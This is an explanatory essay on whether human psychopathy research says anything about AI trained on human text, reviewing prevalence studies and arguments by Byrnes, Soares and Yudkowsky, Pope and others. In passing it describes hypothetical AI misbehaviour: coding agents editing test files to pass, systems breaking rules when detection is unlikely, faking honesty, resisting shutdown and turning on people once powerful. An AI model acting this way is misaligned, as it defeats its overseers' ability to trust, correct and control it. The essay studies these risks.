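# Does human psychopathy tell us anything about AI trained on human text?

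## What psychopathy is, and how language models acquire goals

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes lack of remorse, shallow emotion, deceitfulness and callousness. Some people with these traits are intelligent and outwardly successful, and some writers on AI risk take them as a warning that a machine could also be clever without caring about anyone else. Others reply that the comparison is misleading because people get their motives from genes and upbringing, whereas a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people who do care about others. Much of this debate takes place on internet forums, where people often call the same traits "sociopathy".

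### The clinical picture

The modern concept of psychopathy owes most to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley and his 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*. His patients seemed confident, sociable and well adjusted, and their disorder became apparent only over time, through their actions. Noba's *Psychopathy*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, describes the 16 criteria that Cleckley drew from these cases. Some suggest good health, such as charm, intelligence and an absence of nervousness. Others concern disordered conduct (irresponsibility, failure to plan) or a lack of feeling for other people (no remorse, an inability to love). Cleckley did not think these patients were inherently cruel or violent. The harm they did was more often nonphysical and came from impulsive self-centredness, and his case histories include people who became professors, doctors and businessmen.

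Most research on offenders has since relied on the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed in prisons. A rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. Hare took over most of Cleckley's traits but gave more weight to crime. Three of the items are juvenile delinquency, revocation of parole and criminal versatility, and a callous surgeon with a clean record would score low on these. The items fall into two groups, one covering manipulation and lack of feeling, the other impulsive and antisocial behaviour, and Noba puts the correlation between them at only about 0.5. The comparison with AI is almost entirely about the lack of feeling.

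A cut-off also gives the impression that there are two kinds of people, psychopaths and everyone else. Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007) tested this in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, using a method that detects whether a sample contains distinct groups. The method ranks people on one trait, moves a cut along the scale, and compares the average of another trait above and below the cut at each position. If the sample mixes two distinct groups, the difference should peak where the cut best separates them, whereas a continuum should produce no such peak. The researchers, who included Hare, ran this test and a related one on the PCL-R ratings of 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States, then compared the curves with those from simulated grouped and continuous data. The results clearly favoured a continuum.

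Four earlier studies had reported a distinct class, but Guay and colleagues found serious flaws in all of them. One had added 60 juvenile offenders to a sample of mostly schoolchildren, which can by itself make it look as if there is a separate group. Guay and colleagues left open the possibility that measures closer to the underlying biology might yet reveal one. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* also found differences of degree rather than a separate group, this time in younger people and for traits such as low empathy and deficient guilt. So "psychopath" is rather like "tall" in that people really do differ, but someone has to decide where the word begins to apply.

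### How common it is

A base rate is the frequency of a trait in a population, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The most complete source for psychopathy is *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 people outside prisons and clinics. It estimated the prevalence at 4.5% overall, and at 1.2% when psychopathy was measured with the PCL-R or its short version.

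| Samples | Pooled prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Adults in the community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The share of people classed as psychopaths ranged from 0 to 21% across individual samples, partly because of how researchers set the cut-off. Scores on most questionnaires for psychopathic traits follow a bell curve, and many of these questionnaires have no validated cut-off, so researchers choose one. If they count everyone more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, they will class about 6.7% of any population with such a curve as psychopaths, whatever its average score. A cut-off of 2 standard deviations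 gives 2.3%. The study that reported 21%, of Australian purchasing and supply professionals, used the 1.5 cut-off.

Requiring many extreme traits at once has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) translated six definitions of psychopathy into the terms of one personality questionnaire and applied them to 682 people. For most of the definitions, a person counted as a clinical case only if roughly three quarters of the relevant traits lay at least one standard deviation from the average. Prevalence was between 0 and 1%, with a mean of 0.55%. When they lowered the requirement to around 60% of the traits, the mean tripled to 1.65%. Psychology students had recruited the participants from among their friends and relatives, so neither figure comes from a random sample. Prevalence also depends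 on the cut-off when researchers use the PCL-R, which is 30 by the American convention but often 25 in Europe. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one participant out of 35 reached 30 and another four scored between 25 and 29, so 3% of the sample were psychopaths by the American convention and 14% by the European one.

The choice of instrument may not explain the whole gap between 1.2% and 5.4%, though, because researchers have used different instruments on different groups. When Sanz-García and colleagues included both factors in one analysis, the type of sample still predicted prevalence, while the type of instrument narrowly missed statistical significance. Seven of their 16 samples consisted of university students. The high figure for organisations comes from three studies with 668 people in total.

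A reference class is the group from which one takes a base rate, and the table shows how much the choice of group changes the estimate. A man who manages a purchasing department is an adult, a man and an employee of an organisation. The starting estimate of the probability that he is a psychopath is 4.5% if one uses the rate for adults, 7.9% for men and 12.9% for employees of organisations. None of these is correct in itself, and the reliability of an estimate depends on how closely the new case resembles the group.

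The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen doubts that psychopathy is a real condition. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that the evidence supports none of the most common claims about it. The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025) presents his case against the way courts and prisons use the diagnosis. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, quotes a later essay in which Larsen calls psychopathy a zombie idea, meaning that scientists and the public still believe in it long after it was discredited. As part of his evidence, he says that people with the diagnosis perform no differently from others in experiments on empathy.

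Ava Green, a forensic psychologist, concedes much of this. In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, she cites a review of 66 studies and 5,711 people in which 89% of the tests found no deficit in empathy. She blames the tests, because naming the emotion in a photograph of a face is a narrow skill, and a person may recognise distress without feeling concern, or may switch empathy off when it gets in the way. Her explanation is plausible, but it predicts the same laboratory results as Larsen's view, so the existing experiments cannot show which is right. Green and Larsen both accept that some people behave callously, but they disagree about whether callousness, deceit and the other traits form a single condition.

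### From predicting text to pursuing goals

A language model starts out with no skills and no aims. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which begin at random values. In pretraining, developers run a vast amount of mostly human text through it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is 0.7 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

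Language models learn about motives, even though the training procedure doesn't specify any, because what comes next in a text depends on who is writing it. A letter of condolence and a swindler's email may both open with warm words but continue very differently, so a model that predicts both well must pick up on the kind of author behind each. The trained model can therefore portray many characters, or personas, with their typical traits and motives. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) introduces the term "alignment prior" for the mix of well-behaved and badly behaved conduct that a pretrained model draws on when it takes up a given persona. The mix depends on the data. In experiments that varied only the text about AI, discussion of misbehaving AIs could make the finished model behave worse.

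After pretraining, a model will continue any text in any voice. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually begin by pairing requests with good responses and training the model to predict the responses, with the same penalty as in pretraining. Up to this point, the model is learning by imitation.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a request, and a scorer gives each one a number, called the reward. The scorer may be a second model trained on people's judgements of which answer is better, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The model's weights are then updated to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In one simple version, the weights change in proportion to (*r* − *b*) ∇ log π(*y*|*x*), where *r* is the reward for response *y* to request *x*, *b* is the average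 reward, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model writes that response. The term ∇ log π(*y*|*x*) gives the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Many training methods also add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage.

The right answer in pretraining is whatever the author wrote, but in reinforcement learning it is whatever scores well, even if no person has ever written anything like it.

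None of these steps writes a goal into the model, and the weights contain no list of goals that an engineer could read. When people say that a model has a goal, they usually mean that its behaviour keeps bringing about a certain outcome as circumstances change, and that it finds another route if the first is blocked. In this sense a chess program has the goal of winning, whether or not it has an inner life.

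The goal a model learns can differ from the reward that shaped it. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to write working software and an agent that aims to pass tests will earn the same reward as long as the tests are sound and nobody can tamper with them. Once the agents can edit the test files, they may behave very differently. The developers could not have known from training scores alone which agent they had.

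Some goals are also short-lived. A user can ask a model to play a ruthless negotiator, and the ruthlessness ends with the conversation. The comparison with psychopathy concerns lasting dispositions, so it depends on whether other people's welfare influences what the system does across many tasks and personas, including when ignoring it would be advantageous.

### Three arguments from a base rate

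Writers who bring psychopaths into the debate about AI often refer to a base rate, but they use the term for at least three different inferences. These depend on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken another.

Inference (a) is that capable amoral people exist, so capability does not require caring. It does not depend on how common such people are. One clear case would be enough, provided that the person is really capable and lacks concern for others, rather than feeling it and overriding it. One of Cleckley's professors would be a better example than a prisoner with a long record of bungled schemes. The diagnosis does not have to be sound either, since the argument only requires that such a person exists.

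Applying (a) to machines requires a further premise, that a system can also be capable without caring when it acquires its abilities differently from humans. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the algorithms of the brain, suspects that something specific in human brains tends to make people nice to friends and family, and that it works abnormally in certain personality disorders. He would like to understand it well enough to put something similar into future AIs, if their architecture is enough like the brain's. If caring depends on a separate mechanism like this, a system could lack it and still be competent in every other respect. The human cases are less informative if caring is instead acquired by learning human language and conduct. Either way, (a) raises a possibility without showing how likely it is.

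Inference (b) does involve a number. Evolution fails to instill caring in some percentage of people, so AI training will fail at some rate too. In its weak form, the inference is only that both processes are fallible. The strong form uses the human percentage as an estimate for AI, which requires three more things. First, the human percentage must not depend on the cut-off for psychopathy. Second, there must be a way to count AI failures. One set of weights may run in millions of conversations at once, so it is unclear whether to count bad training runs, bad personas or bad replies. Third, the causes of failure must be similar enough in humans and AI, although genetic differences are among the causes in humans.

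It would also need a measure that works for both. *LLM psychometrics and prompt-induced psychopathy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that psychologists designed and validated their tests for humans. In the experiment it reports, the psychopathy score of GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a short questionnaire rose from 1.2 to 4.7 when the researchers put the prompt into a simple letter-shifting cipher, a change of format that would not affect a person's character.

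The choice of reference class is also disputed. In the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes imagines an optimist who observes that practically all the minds anyone has met, both humans and language models, are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes replies that he is worried about a future "brain-like" AI, roughly a reinforcement-learning agent that plans with a learned model of the world. He considers people and today's chatbots the wrong reference class for such an AI, and a percentage from either group would be relevant only if the AI's motives arose in a similar way.

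According to inference (c), psychopaths wrote some percentage of the training text, so a model trained on it has learned to be like them some of the time. This inference relies on people having written the text, not on how the brain produces motives. *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* states the general idea behind it, that human psychology usefully applies to language models because they learn to simulate humans.

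The percentage in (c) is a share of words, which may differ from the share of people. If 1.2% of writers are psychopaths and they write as much as everyone else, they produce 1.2% of the text. If they write twice as much, they produce 2.4%, or 8.6% if the prevalence is 4.5%. For these authors to affect an assistant's behaviour, their callousness must also leave some trace in what they write. That is far from obvious, because their disorder consists partly in seeming normal, and much of what they write, such as a recipe, is presumably like anyone else's. Finally, the model must draw on what it has learned from them when it acts as an assistant. An alignment prior describes how a model behaves given a particular persona, so a model could imitate a swindler very well on request and hardly ever behave like one when helping a user with a tax return.

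## The view that human amorality is a warning about AI

The most developed version of this warning comes from Byrnes, and most of it rests on inference (a), which requires capable amoral people to exist but not to be common. Byrnes set out the core argument in *Response to nostalgebraist* (2024), a reply to a pseudonymous blogger who had questioned the fear of a future run by AIs. Nostalgebraist could picture superhuman machines with inane goals, but not that such clever machines would fail to notice how much they all lose by constantly undercutting one another.

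### Competence without compassion

Byrnes agrees that the machines would notice, but he doesn't think they would need to be kind to act on it. Companies often cooperate without caring about each other's profits. Because honest dealing is profitable, they sign detailed contracts, put money in escrow, check each other's audited accounts and ask others about a prospective partner's record.

Byrnes concedes that caring has advantages that contracts can't fully match. Selfish partners need lawyers every time something changes, and two firms that each valued the other's profits to some agreed degree could both do better. But selfish parties may be unable to agree on an arrangement that would suit them all, or to keep to it. Byrnes also expects advanced AIs to have options that companies lack, such as jointly designing a successor that both are happy to give their resources to.

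The comparison with companies works best where courts are reliable. Byrnes notes that in countries without a long history of fair contract enforcement, people share drinks and meet each other's families before setting up a joint venture. People rely on personal ties where enforcement is weak, and humans might have very little power to enforce anything against a far more capable machine. He expects an AI without kindness to cooperate with people while it benefits from doing so and to turn on them once it doesn't.

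Unlike a company, a psychopath has a mind. Byrnes mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who carried out a fraud so ambitious that Byrnes doubts he himself could have managed one a hundredth of the size. He also describes an acquaintance who became head of research at a major American university. He concludes that such people are "something close to an existence proof" that a highly intelligent and competent agent can lack any innate drive towards friendship, compassion or connection. Byrnes gives no clinical assessment of either man, whereas Cleckley's professors and doctors had one.

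### Why kindness would need a cause

The existence proof shows only that kindness can be absent. To get from there to a warning, Byrnes adds that if nothing in particular about an AI's code or training would lead it to value kindness for its own sake, we should strongly expect it not to. He calls this a very big "if", because something in the code or training may well favour kindness, and finding out requires examining in detail how the system works. He rejects a cruder argument that some on his side make, that an AI's values are effectively drawn at random from all possible values and so will almost certainly be bad.

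Someone who denies the conditional claim has to believe either that kindness could arise by coincidence or that a sufficiently smart AI would reason its way to it. Byrnes finds the first absurd. He answers the second by reporting that people have tried to persuade psychopaths to be kind because it is right, and that the psychopaths only learned how other people think and became better at manipulating them. He believes he read this in *The Psychopath Test*, a popular science book, but isn't certain, so it is weak evidence. He adds that appealing to psychopaths' own interest in staying out of prison seems to work somewhat better.

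One could equally argue that ruthlessness needs a cause. Byrnes accepts this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, noting that a random object is far more likely to be a dirt clod than a ruthless sociopath. But an AI that could found a company and run it for years would not choose its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. It might want certain outcomes and search for actions that will bring them about. Such a search will turn up lying and cheating whenever they help, unless the objective penalizes them. The only other explanation he thinks would work in practice is that the AI imitates people, and he does not expect an imitator to be ruthless by default.

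### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Human beings also search for ways to get what they want, but most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes's explanation starts from the idea that the brain is a reinforcement-learning system with a built-in reward function, made up of dozens of innate drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he attributes much of human social feeling to a circuit he calls the "compassion / spite circuit", a small set of connected cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The circuit is a hypothesis that Byrnes inferred from general principles of neuroscience and learning algorithms, and as far as he knows nobody has identified the cells.

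The effect of the circuit would depend on whether the brain treats another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about oneself. Byrnes gives each combination a name:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone I admire | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
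| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see a friend suffer. It doesn't always lead to kindness, because a person can also stop the unpleasant feeling by looking away, or by deciding that the friend is unimportant or is really doing fine. Even when it leads to action, the action may be unwelcome. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI with Sympathy Reward alone would be a strange kind of ruthless sociopath, which might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip to maximise their pleasure.

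Byrnes therefore thinks Approval Reward plays the larger part in making people decent. It is strongest when the other person is present and paying attention, but imagination can also trigger it. He explains how this could work using the example of a spider. If the brain sent a punishment signal only when a spider was in view, a person who shut their eyes would feel better, and would learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about. To avoid this, the brain needs a predictor that treats knowing a spider is nearby as similar to seeing one, and sends a real punishment signal in both cases. In the same way, imagining a friend's disapproval would be unpleasant. Someone with this kind of reward function can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

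Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that an ordinary reward signal would not have this effect. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than the belief in the rules one might hope for, because the reward comes only after he notices.

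Suppose the robot gains 1 unit of reward by breaking a rule and loses 10 if its owner catches it. If the probability of being caught is *p*, breaking the rule is worth 1 − 10*p* on average, so a robot that maximises reward will break it whenever *p* is below 10%. More training makes the robot better at judging *p*. Heavier penalties lower the threshold but don't remove it. Approval Reward instead penalises the thought of doing something shameful, and a person can't hide their thoughts from their own brain. Byrnes compares it to a reward function that reads minds.

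The difference may be smaller than this suggests. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. An AI powerful enough to rule out getting caught might lack that restraint. The optimist replies that Byrnes also worries about being caught in lies that nobody would mind, and happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public, so he must be protecting an image of himself as honest. Byrnes concludes that motives like this can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. He also suspects that simply copying Approval Reward into an AI would produce one that lies to win approval, since "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty.

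So even if Byrnes has found the source of human decency, he does not yet know how to reproduce it in a machine. His conditional warning would still hold if the hypothalamus turned out to have nothing to do with decency, as long as human kindness depends on something that an AI's designers might leave out.

### The failings of psychopaths

Many psychopaths are bad at getting what they want, which makes them an imperfect model of a dangerous AI. Cleckley listed failure to plan among his criteria, and Byrnes mentions an unusually strong aversion to tedious work, even when it would advance the person's own schemes. If such failings always came with a lack of guilt, there might be no fully competent amoral agents. Byrnes thinks the failings and the lack of guilt are separate effects of one cause in the brain, though he says he can't prove it. The cause he favours is low physiological arousal,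 which in his model turns down the whole compassion / spite circuit.

Byrnes's later account of Approval Reward links these traits more closely. He argues that when people give up pleasures for months to save for a car, most keep going because they feel proud when they tell their friends about the plan or imagine doing so. If that's right, people with weak Approval Reward should struggle with dull work for much the same reason that they feel little guilt. Psychopaths would then be weaker evidence that an agent could be both ruthless and good at everything.

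A machine would share the weakness only if it also relied on approval to stick to a plan. Byrnes expects a planning AI to act directly on its preferences about the future, and chess programs can already defend a difficult position for a hundred moves without approval. The failings of psychopaths are therefore more a reason to doubt the human cases as proof than to doubt that such a machine is possible.

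### Kindness as an accident

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a similar conclusion from a different theory of empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains are very complicated, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a template, so the easiest way to guess what someone else would think was to pretend to be that person. The pretence was never completely separate from the pretender's own feelings, so people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Soares and Yudkowsky call this a decent guess and say the real history is probably more complicated.

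Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, can't use this shortcut in the same way because the model starts without anything like a human brain. The model must learn about people from scratch. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It may become very good at predicting what people feel without coming to have those feelings itself. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to a robot arm, which works well without blood even though a human arm wouldn't.

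Byrnes's theory implies that the accident Soares and Yudkowsky describe would not be enough. In his view, a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. A brain that winced only because two situations looked alike would soon learn that injuries to other people's toes don't cause it pain, and the wince would fade unless something like Sympathy Reward sustained it. Neither side expects an AI to develop empathy automatically. Engineers would have to build a special reward function if Byrnes is right, or a mind that models people with the same machinery it uses for itself if Soares and Yudkowsky are.

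Soares and Yudkowsky think culture was contingent as well. They credit Christian universalism with a role in ending slavery, and say humanity might not have ended it otherwise. This does not mean developers could raise an AI like a child, because culture affects people through their particular brains, and a different kind of mind would react differently to the same lessons. Soares and Yudkowsky would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think it is much less likely still that such care would spontaneously appear in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

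Soares and Yudkowsky also draw a lesson from how much people's values differ. If natural selection were an engineer trying to create a species that reliably pursued one particular outcome, this variety would be a bad sign, because an engineer would want the same result every time. This argument is the closest the view comes to the weak form of inference (b), that both evolution and AI training are fallible, although Soares and Yudkowsky don't quantify the failures. The analogy is limited because natural selection had no goal of making people kind, so the existence of unkind people doesn't show how often a developer who had that goal would fail.

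### Why psychopathy has not taken over

If compassion arose by accident and leaves people with fewer children, one might expect evolution to have removed it. Soares discusses this objection in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) and sums up the evidence for it as "Sociopathy isn't at fixation". A genetic variant is at fixation when every member of a population carries it. Psychopathy is far from universal, which suggests that removing concern for others does not help people have many more children. People can often tell when someone doesn't really care about them, and they avoid making deals with that person. Really caring, in a way that others can check, may therefore be useful to almost any creature that lives among others. An AI that learned among other agents, with rewards for treating them well, might come to care for the same reason.

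Soares agrees that our ancestors had more children because they were nice, presumably because it helped them form alliances and win trust. But he thinks other traits could have done the same, such as a reputation for honesty backed by a long record, a mind whose workings others can read, or the ability to merge with a potential ally. Companies already rely on reputation. Some of these substitutes might be easier for AIs than for people, who can't let others inspect their minds or merge with each other.

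Soares also argues that an AI that adopted some of its partners' goals might still not be kind in a way we would recognise. That would depend on how far it adopted them, how long its patience lasted, which kinds of cheating it noticed and how it responded to fakers. In humans, these details were shaped by our ancestral environment and by brains that run on slow neurons and few calories. Power corrupts people under certain conditions, and an AI might be corrupted by something that nobody thought to guard against.

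His last reply is that an AI examining its own motives might resolve inconsistencies differently than a human would. Suppose it notices that its niceness is triggered by a smiling person in front of its camera but not by people far away. A human who notices a similar inconsistency may decide to care about distant strangers too. The AI could instead drop the niceness and keep whatever else helps it cooperate. Soares admits that each of his specific examples is implausible, but he argues that small differences in how a mind settles its inner conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up wanting.

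The rarity of psychopathy is some evidence against this view. It suggests that concern for others benefits the people who have it, at least where they live together and can punish or avoid one another. Soares shows that other traits could have brought the same benefits, but not that AI training would be more likely to produce those traits. But the objection depends on the balance of power. Being trusted is useful to someone who needs other people, and the fear is about a machine that no longer needs them.

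### Machines that feel nothing

Some researchers at the University of Southern California apply the comparison to today's AI. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the university's Dornsife College, Crable writes that AI agents may be "by their very nature sociopathic". Psychopaths feel little concern for the pain of others, and an AI feels nothing at all, not even the fear for itself that holds some psychopaths back. Developers have tried to make language models predict human emotions and respond with suitable sympathy, but psychopaths also learn to do this by intellect alone, and it hardly stops them from hurting people.

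The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposes giving machines something to lose. In a 2019 paper with a former student, he described a system that treats certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and tries to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset this balance, and good ones would restore it. According to Damasio, an empathic AI must plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others were happening to itself.

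An AI's lack of feeling is not enough to justify the diagnosis, because it does not establish a lack of restraint. A spreadsheet presumably feels nothing either, and it poses no such danger. Psychopaths do harm because they want things, such as money, sex or excitement, and care too little about who gets hurt. An AI without feelings would be dangerous in this way only if it pursued goals that it could advance by harming people. Byrnes's argument about reward does not depend on whether the AI feels anything.

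Damasio's remedy also runs into the problem of the robot and the button. If the system's "health" falls only when its designers' program detects a bad action, the system has a reason to avoid detection. Crable raises the same worry about threatening an AI with shutdown. A machine that values its own integrity may also have more reason to resist being switched off. It would care about others only if harm to them disturbed its balance whether or not anyone noticed, and that would require a reliable way of recognising harm.

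### What Byrnes grants about imitation

Byrnes does not regard today's chatbots as sociopaths. He grants that AIs trained by imitation, which gain their abilities by predicting what a person would do and then doing it, are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate aren't. He also says that language models show behaviour typical of Approval Reward to some extent. In a comment on *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), he writes that niceness can come from imitation, but he expects none from an AI that chooses its actions by ordinary reinforcement learning or by search. He expects that such an AI would learn to seem helpful if it were told to be helpful.

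Humans are an exception to this rule about reinforcement learning, and Byrnes attributes this to evolution. Each person learns from rewards during a lifetime, but the reward functions themselves varied over many generations, and natural selection favored some that supported niceness in an environment where niceness was an advantage. AI developers could run a similar search, but they would have to train a whole system to test each candidate reward function. Byrnes thinks this would limit them to adjusting a handful of settings in a reward function they had mostly designed themselves. They would also need a way to test which settings would still produce kindness in a world transformed by superintelligence.

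Byrnes's warning is therefore mainly about a kind of AI that does not yet exist. He believes superintelligence will have to outgrow imitation, and he expects AI to become ruthless at that point. Today's chatbots don't learn only by imitation, since developers also use some reinforcement learning, but Byrnes attributes nearly all of their abilities to pretraining.

He criticises Soares and Yudkowsky for presenting the misbehaviour of current models as evidence that disaster is certain unless there is a technical breakthrough. He writes that these models are nice and obedient in some contexts and mean, defiant or just plain weird in others. He thinks this behaviour supports the claim that future models might become ruthless schemers, but not the claim that they definitely will.

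## The view that training on human text breaks the comparison

Soares and Yudkowsky treat humanity as a warning about optimisation in general. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who want many other things. Critics reply that developers train language models very differently, and on text written mostly by people who care about others.

### What natural selection could not control

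Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, set out the difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Pope's essay is about sudden jumps in capability, so only some steps in its argument apply to psychopathy.

A "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, in which civilisation appeared abruptly after millions of years of slow biological change. Pope attributes this jump to humans passing on what they learn through culture. An animal learns throughout its life, but its offspring inherit only its genes, and the rest is lost. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about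 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only 1/10,000 of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into one long training run instead of millions of short ones whose results they delete.

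He compares evolution to an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to design their fuel tanks carefully, but they can learn almost nothing from EVO-Inc.'s record.

Most of this has no bearing on motives, since knowledge can grow quickly whether or not anyone is kind. The part that does apply is that natural selection influences what people want only indirectly. Genes affect how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but a person's values form during life, out of experiences that natural selection doesn't control. A gene can make a child like sugar, but it can't determine whether the child grows up with honey or ice cream. Natural selection also doesn't correct a child who is learning the wrong lesson, because it acts only through how many descendants the child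 eventually has.

Developers select the training text, decide what to reward, test the model during training and can change course if they dislike the results. Pope also observes that today's models get their values much more from their data than from technical choices such as the architecture. But developers' control is imprecise, because nobody reads all the trillions of tokens in the training text, and when a trained model does the scoring, even its makers don't know exactly what it rewards.

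Another relevant argument concerns changes of environment. Contraception is a standard example of human motives differing from what natural selection favoured, and some writers take it as a sign that an AI could behave well in training and differently after release. Pope objects that modern people learned their values in the modern world, so they are more like a new model trained on new data than an old model in a new setting.

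These points count mainly against inference (b), which treats the percentage of people who lack concern for others as a guide to how often AI training will fail. That percentage comes from a process whose results are far less controlled than those of AI training. The points don't affect inference (a), that capability doesn't require caring because capable amoral people exist. That inference needs only examples of such people, however they came about.

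Newer training methods have made AI training somewhat more like evolution. Models now often reason at length before they answer, and developers may reward only the final answer, much as natural selection acts on an animal's descendants and not on how it lived. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this revives the analogy. Another replied that developers can also score the reasoning itself, and that the model already represents human values when this training starts, whereas each newborn has to learn them from scratch. The second commenter also expected developers to abandon reasoning in readable English because other formats may work better, which would lose part of the advantage.

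### Whether an explained event still counts as evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes Pope's conclusion in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that an event still counts as evidence once we understand why it happened. Otherwise, we would have to throw out most historical comparisons. He imagines a different past, in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He thinks it would be crazy for people in that world to expect exactly the same of AI as we do. He even thinks EVO-Inc. would be informative, because if a company had come to dominate the car market with landmines for hubcaps, we would learn something about how far to trust carmakers.

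Pope answered in a comment, using probabilities. Let *H* be the hypothesis that powerful optimisation processes generally cause sharp left turns, and *E* the fact that human evolution included one. Bayes' rule gives the odds on *H* after learning *E*:

P(*H*|*E*) / P(not *H*|*E*) = [P(*E*|*H*) / P(*E*|not *H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)]

As Pope reads him, Soares thinks *E* was almost certain if *H* is true and very unlikely otherwise, so the ratio in the first bracket on the right is huge. Pope thinks *E* was almost certain either way, because each lifetime's learning was wasted. The ratio is then about 1, and *E* doesn't change the odds. He adds that most pairs of facts are unrelated in this way, and gives the example of the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear programme.

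Mowshowitz is right that *E* is still evidence unless the ratio is exactly 1, but it may be very weak evidence. If P(*E*|not *H*) is 0.9 and P(*E*|*H*) is 1, someone who gave *H* a 10% chance should raise that to 11%. For psychopathy, let *H* be the hypothesis that optimisation processes in general tend to produce some capable minds that don't care about others, and let *E* be the existence of psychopaths. Differences in genes and upbringing would probably have made some people callous even if *H* were false, so *E* supports *H* only weakly.

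Another of Mowshowitz's objections is harder to answer. If modern people differ from ancient people because they learned from different data, then what a mind ends up wanting depends heavily on the details of its training. Developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems, and he asks why that should reassure anyone. Pope replied that a system's motives can come only from those details. That is true, but it means Pope's view is reassuring only if developers get them right.

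### Evolution as a success story

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts evolution as evidence and argues that it is good news. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and thinks humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop serving its genes, archaeologists should have found ruins left by other intelligent species, such as dinosaurs or elephants, that stopped reproducing. People use contraception, but they also care about bloodlines and legacies. If too few people wanted children, the genes of those who did would become more common.

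Several commenters objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large totals. One imagined a gene that slightly helps its carriers but harms the species, and a second gene that does the reverse. The harmful gene will spread even if the species dies out, and the helpful one will disappear. By this standard people do rather badly, because many of those with the most freedom to choose have fewer children than they could. Cannell considered this a detail, since any reasonable measure would count extinction as failure and humans have not gone extinct.

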